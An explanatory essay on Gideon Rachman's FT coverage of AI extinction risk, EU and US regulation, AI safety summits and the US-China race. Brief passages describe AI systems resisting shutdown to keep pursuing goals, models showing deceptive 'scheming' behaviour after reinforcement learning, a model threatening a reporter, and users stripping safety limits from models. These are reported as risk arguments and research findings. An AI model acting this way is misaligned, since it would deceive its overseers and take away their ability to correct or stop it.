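# Gideon Rachman on the politics of AI risk, safety summits and regulation

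## Rachman and the warnings that AI could end humanity

Gideon Rachman is a British journalist who has been the chief foreign affairs columnist of the *Financial Times* (FT) since 2006. He started at the BBC World Service in 1984 and spent 15 years at *The Economist*, with postings in Brussels, Washington and Bangkok, before joining the FT, according to the Lowy Institute's profile *Gideon Rachman*. He is a nonresident fellow at the institute, an Australian think tank. The World Economic Forum's *Gideon Rachman* credits him with three books: *Zero-Sum World* (2010), *Easternisation* (2016) and *Age of the Strongman* (2022). In autumn 2026 he was promoting another, *War is Interested in You*, about the danger of a third world war.

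He also hosts a weekly Financial Times podcast, *The Rachman Review*, which the FT presents as conversations with "decision-makers and thinkers". Episodes last about half an hour, and in most of them Rachman questions a single guest. The freely available record of his work on AI risk consists mainly of the short descriptions that the FT publishes with these episodes; the transcripts are on the newspaper's own site. Each description gives the guest, the question and the news behind the conversation. The descriptions have no byline and refer to Rachman in the third person, so a producer may have written them. None of them gives Rachman's own view of how likely an AI catastrophe is, or reports the guest's answers at any length. The guests have set out their views in books and other interviews.

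### The alarm of 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months specialists' worry that AI could end humanity was front-page news. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had already warned in 2014 of machines that would out-invent human scientists and out-manipulate human leaders.

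In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its signers asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. The argument appeared in Rachman's own newspaper in April, in an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth wanted companies to compete less, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which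 tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

Then in May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a one-sentence statement calling "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds signed, including Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. The statement was presumably easier for the company heads to sign because it contained no demands on anyone in particular, while the letter had called for definite action by their companies.

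Extinction risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk", often used in its place, is a broader term. McNicoll (2021), in *Toby Ord The Precipice*, quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the "permanent destruction of human potential", which also covers a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat such outcomes differently from other disasters. In a thought experiment that Maheshwari retells in *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, he compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war was worse by far more than the extra one per cent of deaths would suggest, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

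The argument that chatbot technology could lead to human extinction goes roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at nearly all mental work, and they train these systems rather than write them line by line. A guest of the political scientist Yascha Mounk compared training to turning trillions of knobs, trillions of times. Engineers understand the procedure that turns the knobs, but nobody quite knows why the resulting system can hold a conversation. When a model does something nobody intended, such as threatening a reporter, its makers cannot work out exactly why. Because they cannot read a system's goals, they cannot be sure it has the goals they meant to give it. This matters little with a weak system, since its owners can switch it off and train it again. A system that plans better than its owners might prevent them from doing so, because almost any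 goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers, hold the bleakest view. According to The Spectator, they think a superintelligence would have goals utterly foreign to ours and would, without malice, use up what humans need or are made of. They also expect this to happen fast once AI systems improve themselves, with a machine doing a thousand years of human thinking in a month.

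These steps are not equally well supported. It is common knowledge in the industry that developers cannot fully explain or steer their models. Most of the dispute is about the forecast that an unintended goal in a very capable system would be lethal and that nobody would catch it in time. The comparison with nuclear war has drawn separate criticism. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, rejects the likeness to a sudden nuclear strike as too simple, and warns that the same all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

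### From pathogens and thinking machines to a backlash

On 3 September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Rachman interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk. According to the summary of The Rachman Review's *Putting existential risk on the agenda* (2020), Ord told him that the biggest threats to human existence were man-made pathogens and thinking machines, not nuclear war or climate change "as some might think".

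Rachman returned to AI in July 2023, two months after the one-sentence statement, in an episode of The Rachman Review titled *How much should we fear artificial intelligence?* Despite the title, he and his guest, the law professor Anu Bradford, mostly discussed rival ways of regulating AI. In another episode, probably from the same summer judging by the news stories listed with it, he interviewed Jason Matheny. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, and had directed technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council. Rachman asked him whether politicians were doing enough to protect humanity from nuclear war, a deadly pandemic or "AI without guardrails", the same three dangers named in the May statement.

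By March 2026, people had stopped talking about the end of the world and begun using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Meanwhile, a broader and more everyday resentment of AI grew. More than 70 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Financial Times newsletter *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*. FT opinion pieces collected by the aggregator QOSHE include "Why Americans dread AI" on 12 May 2026 and "The new Luddite movement" on 23 May. The FT's editorial of 27 May, "Preventing a 'Chernobyl moment' in AI", gives the newspaper's view rather than Rachman's. It called a White House order on testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) a significant first step.

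The next day, 28 May, he released *The backlash against AI*, an episode of The Rachman Review. The guest was Sebastian Mallaby, who had written *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis and his company, Google DeepMind. They discussed the growing hostility to AI, why people were worried, and what governments could do to reduce the risks of "the coming technological revolution". Extinction does not appear in the episode's description. The articles the FT listed with it suggest a mixture of fears. They covered AI's effect on the economy, the threat to consulting firms, how easily people had stripped the safety limits from Meta's and Google's models, and an appeal by the Pope that, according to the headline, could not change the risky logic of the AI race.

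Asked in The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* where he stood between salvation and destruction, Mallaby gave what he called "a slightly have-it-both-ways answer". He saw enormous benefits for science and medicine, and serious dangers from cyberattacks, new biological weapons and systems that turn against people. He came to believe in the last danger only while reporting the book. Mallaby is a journalist and historian of finance who came to the question from outside, so his change of mind is some evidence about the industry. It is weaker evidence about the dangers of AI itself, because a writer who spends a long time among people who fear their own product may pick up their fear. Mallaby and Mounk discussed why those people keep building it, and Mounk observed that some of the major efforts to advance AI had begun partly as attempts to understand its dangers.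 Mallaby has also described an "AI trilemma" for American policymakers, in which staying ahead of China is one of three conflicting goals.

### Ord's return, autumn 2026

Four months later, the fear that AI could end humanity was back in the news. The historian Niall Ferguson describes the sequence with some irritation in *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), dated 23 September. CNN interviewed a former Anthropic insider under a headline about AI killing all humans by 2030, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside the leading firms and common safety standards among democracies, with some coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Ferguson thought the sudden agreement was itself a bad sign. Foreign-policy analysts, Rachman's usual company,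 were more guarded than hostile. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the London institute Chatham House, took Anthropic's warning seriously but did not accept it "as cover for entrenching US labs" or for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

Rachman's episode "Could AI really end humanity?" followed around the start of October, just before a Rachman Review episode on the first round of Brazil's presidential election. The FT said it was prompted by "high-profile AI safety incidents" and industry figures' warnings about the speed of progress. The guest was again Ord, by now a senior researcher in AI governance at Oxford. The questions for him were whether anyone can regulate the technology effectively and whether it is already "too late to put the AI genie back in the bottle".

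Ord argues that for most of human history, the dangers that could end the species were natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and were very unlikely in any given century. Nuclear weapons, and then biotechnology and AI, gave people the means to do it themselves, and those means have grown faster than people's care in handling them. *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six from all causes. Ord's estimate for AI that does not share human aims is one in ten, the largest single risk, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Rachman's listeners heard this ranking in 2020. Ord's number for nuclear war is so low because he counts only outcomes from which humanity never recovers, and he expects that some people would survive even a very large war.

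Ord's one in ten is a judgement rather than a measured frequency, and he treats it as accurate only to the order of magnitude. He started from the view, common among experts at the time, that there was about an even chance of machines outdoing people at almost every task within the century. An overall risk of one in ten then implies a one in five chance of disaster if such machines arrive. A reader who accepts that implied risk but now thinks the machines are nearly certain to arrive would put the overall risk at about one in five. This calculation uses the 2020 figures and is not Ord's own revision.

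Ord has revised his reasoning. In Metacast's *Toby Ord* (2025), a podcast summary from November, he describes a risk that has gone from speculative to serious. Early language models predicted text and did not pursue goals. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a result, and the models began to show goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour, which researchers call scheming. Ord also counts misuse as a risk, for instance by people who want help with a biological weapon. His later argument relies less on hypothetical machines than the book had to, although deceiving a tester is still very different from overpowering a civilisation.

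### A reply from the sceptics

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the May 2023 statement on the day it appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. On this view, the companies that warn of extinction are a large part of the danger, and a government that lets them define the problem will look for it in the wrong place. One can accept this argument without thinking AI is harmless, and it fits much of what has gone wrong with earlier inventions.

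Lazar and colleagues' argument, though, depends on somebody being in control. If developers can steer their systems, what matters most is who owns the systems and who holds the owners to account, but if developers can't, better owners will help less than Lazar and colleagues suppose. The deceptive behaviour that Ord cites counts somewhat against them, since nobody ordered it, but it isn't decisive because people still choose how widely to release a model and what to connect it to. Stricter rules on the companies would be a sensible response whether the main problem is ownership or a lack of control.

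In autumn 2026, Ball made the reply more bluntly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry had imposed. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separated AI safety from AI doom, so that a person can care about safety without expecting doom. Ball's claim is hard to square with the dates, because Hawking's warning and Ord's book both came before the commercial boom. Ord is also not a promoter of the companies. He has pointed out that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in minutes. Ball has a stronger case about who benefits now. One article the FT listed with the Ord episode reported that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale. But a company has legal reasons to disclose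 every danger it can think of to investors, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic was either sincere or trying to sell itself.

The 2023 description attributed the alarm to "scientists", while the autumn 2026 description attributed it to industry figures and actual incidents. The contrast is limited, because the reading list for the Bradford episode already included a report of AI executives comparing the threat to pandemics and nuclear war. The political question changed more clearly. With Bradford, Rachman discussed how the American, European and Chinese approaches to regulation differed. By the time he spoke to Ord, the FT was asking whether any regulation could still work.

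## European and American regulation, and Trump's change of course

The Rachman Review released Rachman's half-hour conversation with Anu Bradford on 6 July 2023. Bradford, who teaches at Columbia University, had written *The Brussels Effect* (2020), on the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world, and was about to publish *Digital Empires*, on the contest between the United States, China and Europe to regulate technology. The European Parliament had settled its version of the AI Act three weeks before the episode, and one of the articles The Rachman Review listed with it reported that the draft had alarmed European companies.

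### Bradford's three models

In *Digital Empires*, Bradford calls the American model market-driven. Its premise is that companies innovate best when governments leave them alone, and that the state should step in mainly for national security. The European model is rights-driven. Under it, the state has a duty to protect people's privacy, dignity and democratic institutions, and to ensure that the gains from technology reach more than a few firms. China's model is state-driven. The government builds up its technology companies to increase growth and national power, and also uses them for censorship and surveillance.

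Suppose a company has trained a frontier model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Under a purely market-driven regime, the company would decide what to test and when to release the model. Courts would deal with any harm afterwards under existing laws, unless officials saw a threat to national security.

The rules that the EU adopted in 2024 require a company to document its AI model and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations, the company must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply.

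In China, a company offering such a model to the public would need to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Beijing published those rules a week after Rachman's episode, and they also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Much of the Chinese check therefore concerns the political content of a model's answers, and a government can police that very strictly while doing little about catastrophic risks.

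Bradford also describes a contest between governments and the companies. Bradford (2026) gives it more prominence in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, arguing that the big AI firms are gaining unprecedented power over states while the rivalry between the great powers intensifies.

### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread abroad because global firms adopt them everywhere. A company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people has to follow EU rules there. If those rules are the strictest in the world, a product that meets them will usually be legal elsewhere too. And if making two versions costs more than complying everywhere, the company sells the European version to everyone, even though no foreign parliament has voted for the rules. Microsoft did something similar in 2018, when it extended the main rights in the EU's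 new data protection law to its customers worldwide.

Bradford sets five conditions for this. The market must be large, and its regulators must be competent and want strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. It must also be too expensive for the company to make different versions of its product for different markets.

Software companies can often offer different products in different markets. Meta launched its social network Threads in about a hundred countries the day before the Bradford episode came out, but kept it out of the EU until December because it was unsure how European rules would apply. Frontier AI companies can likewise block European users or give them a feature a year late. But training a model costs so much that hardly any company would train a separate one for Europe, so European rules about training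 data or testing before release could well affect the models used elsewhere.

The effect also depends on Europe's willingness to keep its own rules. *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him* (2025), an essay first published in the *New York Times* and then in The Salt Lake Tribune, argues that Europe can still stand in the way of a president who wants American AI companies free of regulation. Three months earlier, Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) had warned that the EU's own turn towards deregulation was putting its credibility as a norm-setter at risk. Other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU is already cutting back.

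Rachman himself is brief and unenthusiastic about the Brussels effect. In an FT column published seventeen days before the episode, Rachman (2023), *Europe has fallen behind America and the gap is growing*, he wrote that "some point proudly" to the worldwide reach of EU rules, but that it would be "better to lead the world in creating wealth rather than regulating it".

### Why Europe lags

In the same column, Rachman predicted that AI would be "dominated by American and Chinese firms". That forecast has held up. The Korea Times' *Europe's AI Dolce Vita?* describes the EU as likely to be one of the AI revolution's biggest losers.

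In the text that The Irish Times reprinted, Rachman attributes Europe's lag to a shortage of leading universities, thin capital markets, expensive energy and a lack of scale, rather than to regulation. Only one EU university made the top 30 in each of the two world rankings he consulted. Paul Achleitner of Deutsche Bank told him that Europe was "almost totally dependent on US capital markets", partly because it has few large pension funds. European industry was typically paying three or four times as much for energy as its American competitors. When Europe did produce a promising technology company, an American one often bought it, as Microsoft bought Skype in 2011 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

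Rachman quotes two analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations, who say that the EU economy was somewhat larger than the American one in 2008, but that by 2022 the American economy was nearly a third larger than those of the EU and Britain combined. These figures are in dollars, so part of the shift reflects the euro's fall from about $1.47 to about $1.05, which cut the dollar value of a given amount of European output by over a quarter. Even in constant dollars, though, growth since 2010 has been twice as fast in the United States as in Britain and the EU's four biggest economies, according to the Financial Times' *Capitalism is in worse shape in Europe*.

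That article, a guest column by the investor Ruchir Sharma, makes the case against European government that Rachman left out. Sharma thinks high spending and heavy regulation have crushed productivity. His best example is that many French firms avoid growing because costly rules apply once they have more than 50 employees. Big companies can afford the lawyers, so the rules also protect them from smaller rivals.

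The French example plausibly explains how rules keep companies small, but it concerns employment law. AI law can't have caused a lag that was already clear when Google bought DeepMind, ten years before the AI Act. Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the Act, yet Rachman thinks it suffers from "an exaggerated version" of the EU's problems of scale. Britain is an imperfect test of regulation's effect, though, because it kept a good deal of EU law, including the data protection rules.

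The rival explanations also have weaknesses. American start-ups have raised about five times as much venture capital as European ones over a decade, according to The Signal (2024), but investors go where they expect profits, so Europe's shortage of capital may be partly a result of its other problems. Slow Boring's *How Obama (and Trump and Biden) beat Europe*, a response to Rachman's column, discusses energy as an explanation. Energy works as an explanation for factories and the data centres that AI now needs, but less well for Europe's failure to produce a Google or an Amazon, since both companies grew up before the American shale boom.

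Scale is the strongest explanation for Europe's lag in technology. The American federal budget equals about 24 per cent of GDP and the EU's about 1 per cent, as the New Statesman points out, and Europe's technology firms are spread over half a dozen centres. Regulation could even help with scale, because a start-up that faces 27 national rulebooks might gain from a single European one. In a 2024 law review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford similarly blamed Europe's fragmented market, its shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure and its trouble attracting foreign talent. Regulation probably holds back some European companies, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main cause.

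### The AI Act and its delay

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses, which include sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, are legal if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no new duties for most other software, such as spam filters. The rules for general-purpose models, described above, are separate from these tiers and began to apply in August 2025.

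The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The amendment also tightened the law by adding a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which took effect in December 2026.

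Companies gained time, but the structure of the law survived. The economist Raghuram Rajan would probably see this as typical of the EU. In *AI regulation tradeoffs* (2025), he argues that the United States tends to regulate too little and too late while the EU does too much too soon, and that the world may be best off if they continue to differ. But his argument depends on both sides maintaining their approaches. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a complete reversal in Washington and a growing "regulatory chill" in the EU, which would make the EU a much weaker counterweight to the United States.

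### Washington from Biden to Trump

The public evidence of Rachman's interest in domestic American AI policy is his podcast questions and the articles the FT listed with them. Neither gives his opinion of the individual measures.

In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold, to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's safeguards within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025, according to the Arizona Daily Star. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters feared a patchwork of local rules, a worry summed up in the title of ITIF's *US AI Laws Risk Becoming More ‘European’ Than Europe’s* (2025). In July the administration released its action plan, "Winning the AI Race", which assumes that whichever country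 dominates AI will gain overwhelming advantages, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ferguson (2026) judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that by June 2026 Washington had resisted the states' initiatives and passed the responsibility to Congress.

The policies described so far were deregulatory, but the picture in 2026 is more mixed. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Accelerate like hell* (2026) points out that in the next sentence he vowed to use the full power of the presidency to make the company co-operate.

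Then the government began to take an interest in the models themselves. By early May, Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to give officials early access to new models for national security tests, and Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, wrote that the White House had abandoned its light-touch approach. It did so mainly because of what the models could do. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as extraordinarily good at hacking, says they could become capable advisers to bioterrorists, and finds it understandable that the administration wanted to act before a disaster.

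In June the administration went further and barred foreigners from a leading Anthropic model. Comment pieces in the FT identified the model as Mythos, while Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* calls it Fable. Silicon Continent took the early reports to mean that officials wanted to shut off the model for everyone, including Americans, and that export controls were the easiest tool available. Later that month OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* said that getting permission to release a new model was, like tipping, voluntary only in name.

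Two FT editorials listed by QOSHE criticise the White House for seemingly opposite reasons. In April the newspaper argued that America was trusting the AI industry too much to police itself, and in June it called the controls on Anthropic "capricious". The criticisms are compatible if both are about the lack of settled rules. A company subject to the AI Act can read its duties in advance and go to court over them, while an American company in June 2026 had to guess what the White House would accept.

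By the autumn Trump was again speaking as if no controls were needed. An article listed with The Rachman Review's Toby Ord episode reported Trump's praise for technology bosses' "self-regulation" of AI. In press extracts that Ross collects on a personal website, Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This describes the policy of 2026 fairly well, with few general rules and a president who intervenes when he chooses. Bradford's market-driven model allows such intervention through its exception for national security, although that exception now covers the industry's most important products.

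### Europe's dependence on American AI

Rachman's strongest words about the Trump administration and Europe concern power in general rather than AI. In February 2025, on his first trip abroad as vice-president, JD Vance attacked EU overregulation (Kilian and Rothe, 2025, *Trump is a gift to European AI*) and told the Munich Security Conference that Europe's main threat came from within. Rachman, who was in Munich, responded to the speech in a column, *Vance's real warning to Europe*. He leaves aside the dispute over technology rules and argues that the United States is no longer a reliable ally and is, "for now", also an adversary. He writes that Trump would use any leverage he had, so Europeans should start "de-risking", which means finding and removing their dangerous dependencies on America. He names two, American weapons and critical infrastructure run by Elon Musk.

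In 2023 Rachman wrote that Europe's dependence on American technology, energy, capital and arms was undermining its hopes of "strategic autonomy". In his 2025 column he describes much the same dependence, but expects Washington to use it.

Others soon applied the idea to software. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reported European rumours of an American "kill switch" after Washington cut off intelligence and weapons to Ukraine. By February 2026, four months before the Anthropic shutdown, the EU had begun to loosen its ties to American technology. None of the officials and experts interviewed for Foreign Policy's *Europe Is Decoupling From U.S. Tech* (2026) thought a deliberate cut-off was far-fetched.

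Silicon Continent argues that Washington's decision to cut off the model was not aimed at Europe, and that depending on foreign AI models is much like depending on Google's search, maps and email, which Europeans have done for twenty years and rather well out of it. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, is more worried, because a country can keep its living standards and still be vulnerable if foreigners control the technology it needs to go on producing. Dubach's argument is stronger. Washington's motive matters little to a European company that has lost access to its supplier, and a government that has cut off a model once for its own reasons could do it again as a threat. Models that anyone can download would help only in part, since Europe would still need foreign chips and cloud services to run them.

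Sebastian Mallaby, Rachman's guest in May 2026, has advised European leaders to give up the "pipe dream" of total independence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he recommends building on the few parts of the supply chain where Europe is already strong, such as the British chip designer Arm and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. ASML was one of only two European companies that Rachman found among the world's twenty largest technology firms in 2023. Mallaby also expects Europe to have to follow the United States on regulation (roughly the Brussels effect in reverse), according to Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026).

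## Safety summits and the race with China

Neither the EU nor the US can regulate AI companies in China, so limits that bind everyone would need an international agreement. Governments have held a series of AI safety summits since November 2023, which have produced declarations and some useful testing arrangements but no binding limits. These results are relevant to Rachman's question to Toby Ord about whether regulation can work.

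### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its first aim was to get governments to agree on what the danger was. A commentary on PoliticsHome before the meeting complained that there was "no shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI" and expressed hope that the summit would create one. The speed of progress worried the delegates most. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, or nearly sixfold a year.

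Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that 28 countries had signed the resulting policy paper, the Bletchley Declaration. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* notes that the United States and China were both among them. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could do "catastrophic" harm and promised joint study of the risks, but it required nothing of any company. The more practical results came alongside it, when Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test models and several leading companies agreed to let governments examine new models before release. China was not part of that agreement.

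The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* concludes that the meeting moved AI safety forward "for all the carping". Some of the criticism concerned the guest list. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that participants from outside government were told of their invitations a month or less beforehand, when a British visa took three weeks on average, and that this helped make the list so uniform. The article expressed hope for something more like the UN climate conferences. Later summits were larger but dealt less with catastrophic risk, perhaps because more governments had to agree on the wording.

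At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing a model.

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. A leaked draft of the closing statement had no firm commitments and barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. *The Times* reported that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." He attacked burdensome regulation and, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard worldwide".

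About 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance complained of too much regulation, while the British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. Within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. China's signature is weak evidence of restraint, since the statement required so little of its signatories. Rachman's column on Vance that month is about the Munich speech three days later, not his speech at the summit.

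India hosted the fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused more on spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries and ended in another voluntary declaration.

France tried again on 9 November 2026 with a smaller group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Call could still be useful if it helps companies tell each other about accidents quickly, but it can't reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

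### The battle for AI supremacy

On 13 November 2025 Rachman released an episode of his podcast titled "The battle for AI supremacy". His guests were John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor, and the technology journalist Caiwei Chen. They discussed America's strengths in chips and research, and China's strategy of offering cheaper, open models. Rachman was again the interviewer, and the arguments about the race in the rest of this section are not his.

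An open model is one whose developer publishes the trained system so that anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own computers. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US Congress, explains how the two countries' strategies diverged. American laboratories have bet that more computing power will produce transformative abilities. China has less computing power, partly because of American controls on chip exports, and has concentrated on open development and on putting AI to use across its economy.

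By the summer of 2026 the Chinese strategy was hurting American companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that businesses were leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones even before the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios suggested that building the world's smartest models might no longer be enough to win, and that America's best models might become expensive niche products.

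Open models also make restraint harder to organise. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers if it finds a dangerous flaw, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The controls in any agreement on open models would therefore have to apply before release.

### Why neither side wants to slow down alone

StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* reports a conversation between Sebastian Mallaby and Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk. Mallaby said that either all countries should go slowly and safely on AI or none should, because a country that slows down alone faces a growing threat from those that don't.

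An example from elementary game theory, not from Rachman, shows how this works. Countries A and B each decide whether to slow down their riskiest AI work or race ahead. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each country, counting both safety and power.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

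Both countries do best if both slow down. A should slow down if it is sure that B will, because 4 is better than 3, but it should race if it is sure that B will race, because 2 is better than 0.

Usually A can't be sure that B will slow down. If the chance that B does is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is the better choice only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so A races even if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B will keep its word. B makes the same calculation about A, and they can end up in a race that neither wanted.

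A larger prize for winning makes the problem worse. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects to dominate the world for good. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, so even complete trust wouldn't help. Some people in Washington have seen AI roughly this way. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration's chip controls were based partly on a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would gain irreversible dominance.

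Inspection reduces both what a country gains by cheating and what it loses by being cheated. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a country that secretly races, early enough for the other to start racing again, so that both get 2. In the first version of the example, A now needs only 40 per cent confidence in B instead of 67. In the second, a cheat can expect 3.5, halfway between 5 and 2, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement. Slowing down becomes sensible again if A is at least two-thirds confident in B. Inspectors have to catch cheating early, because finding out after the other side has won would change nothing.

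### Could anyone check?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, expects China to cheat on an AI treaty. It argues that Americans would mostly comply because their courts would enforce the treaty, whereas the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China complied. It cites Germany after the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. It also thinks Beijing wants AI arms control because China is behind.

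The Soviet record is a good argument for inspectors and against trusting Beijing's signature. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Washington later accused Russia of breaking that treaty, but the inspections had ended by then.

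*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the Cold War system as a combination of treaties, verification, intelligence, early warning and export controls. It credits this imperfect regime with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and helping to prevent their use since 1945. Parts of it could carry over to AI. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so satellites can spot the largest data centres and inspectors could count the chips inside. It is harder to establish what the chips are doing, because the same ones can train a weapons model or answer customers' emails. Inspectors who looked more closely might learn commercial or military secrets. And if researchers find ways to get the same abilities from much less computing power, counting chips will become less effective.

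Whether an agreement would favour China depends on its terms. A fixed ceiling on what models can do would let China catch up, while a rule that slowed both countries proportionally would leave the American lead roughly intact. Beijing also has reason for distrust, since a later American president could abandon a treaty almost as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's AI safeguards.

The US and China have reached one narrow understanding. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), an FT commentary in The Irish Times, goes much further, calling for "some sort of AI disarmament treaty" between the two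 countries. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of such a treaty.

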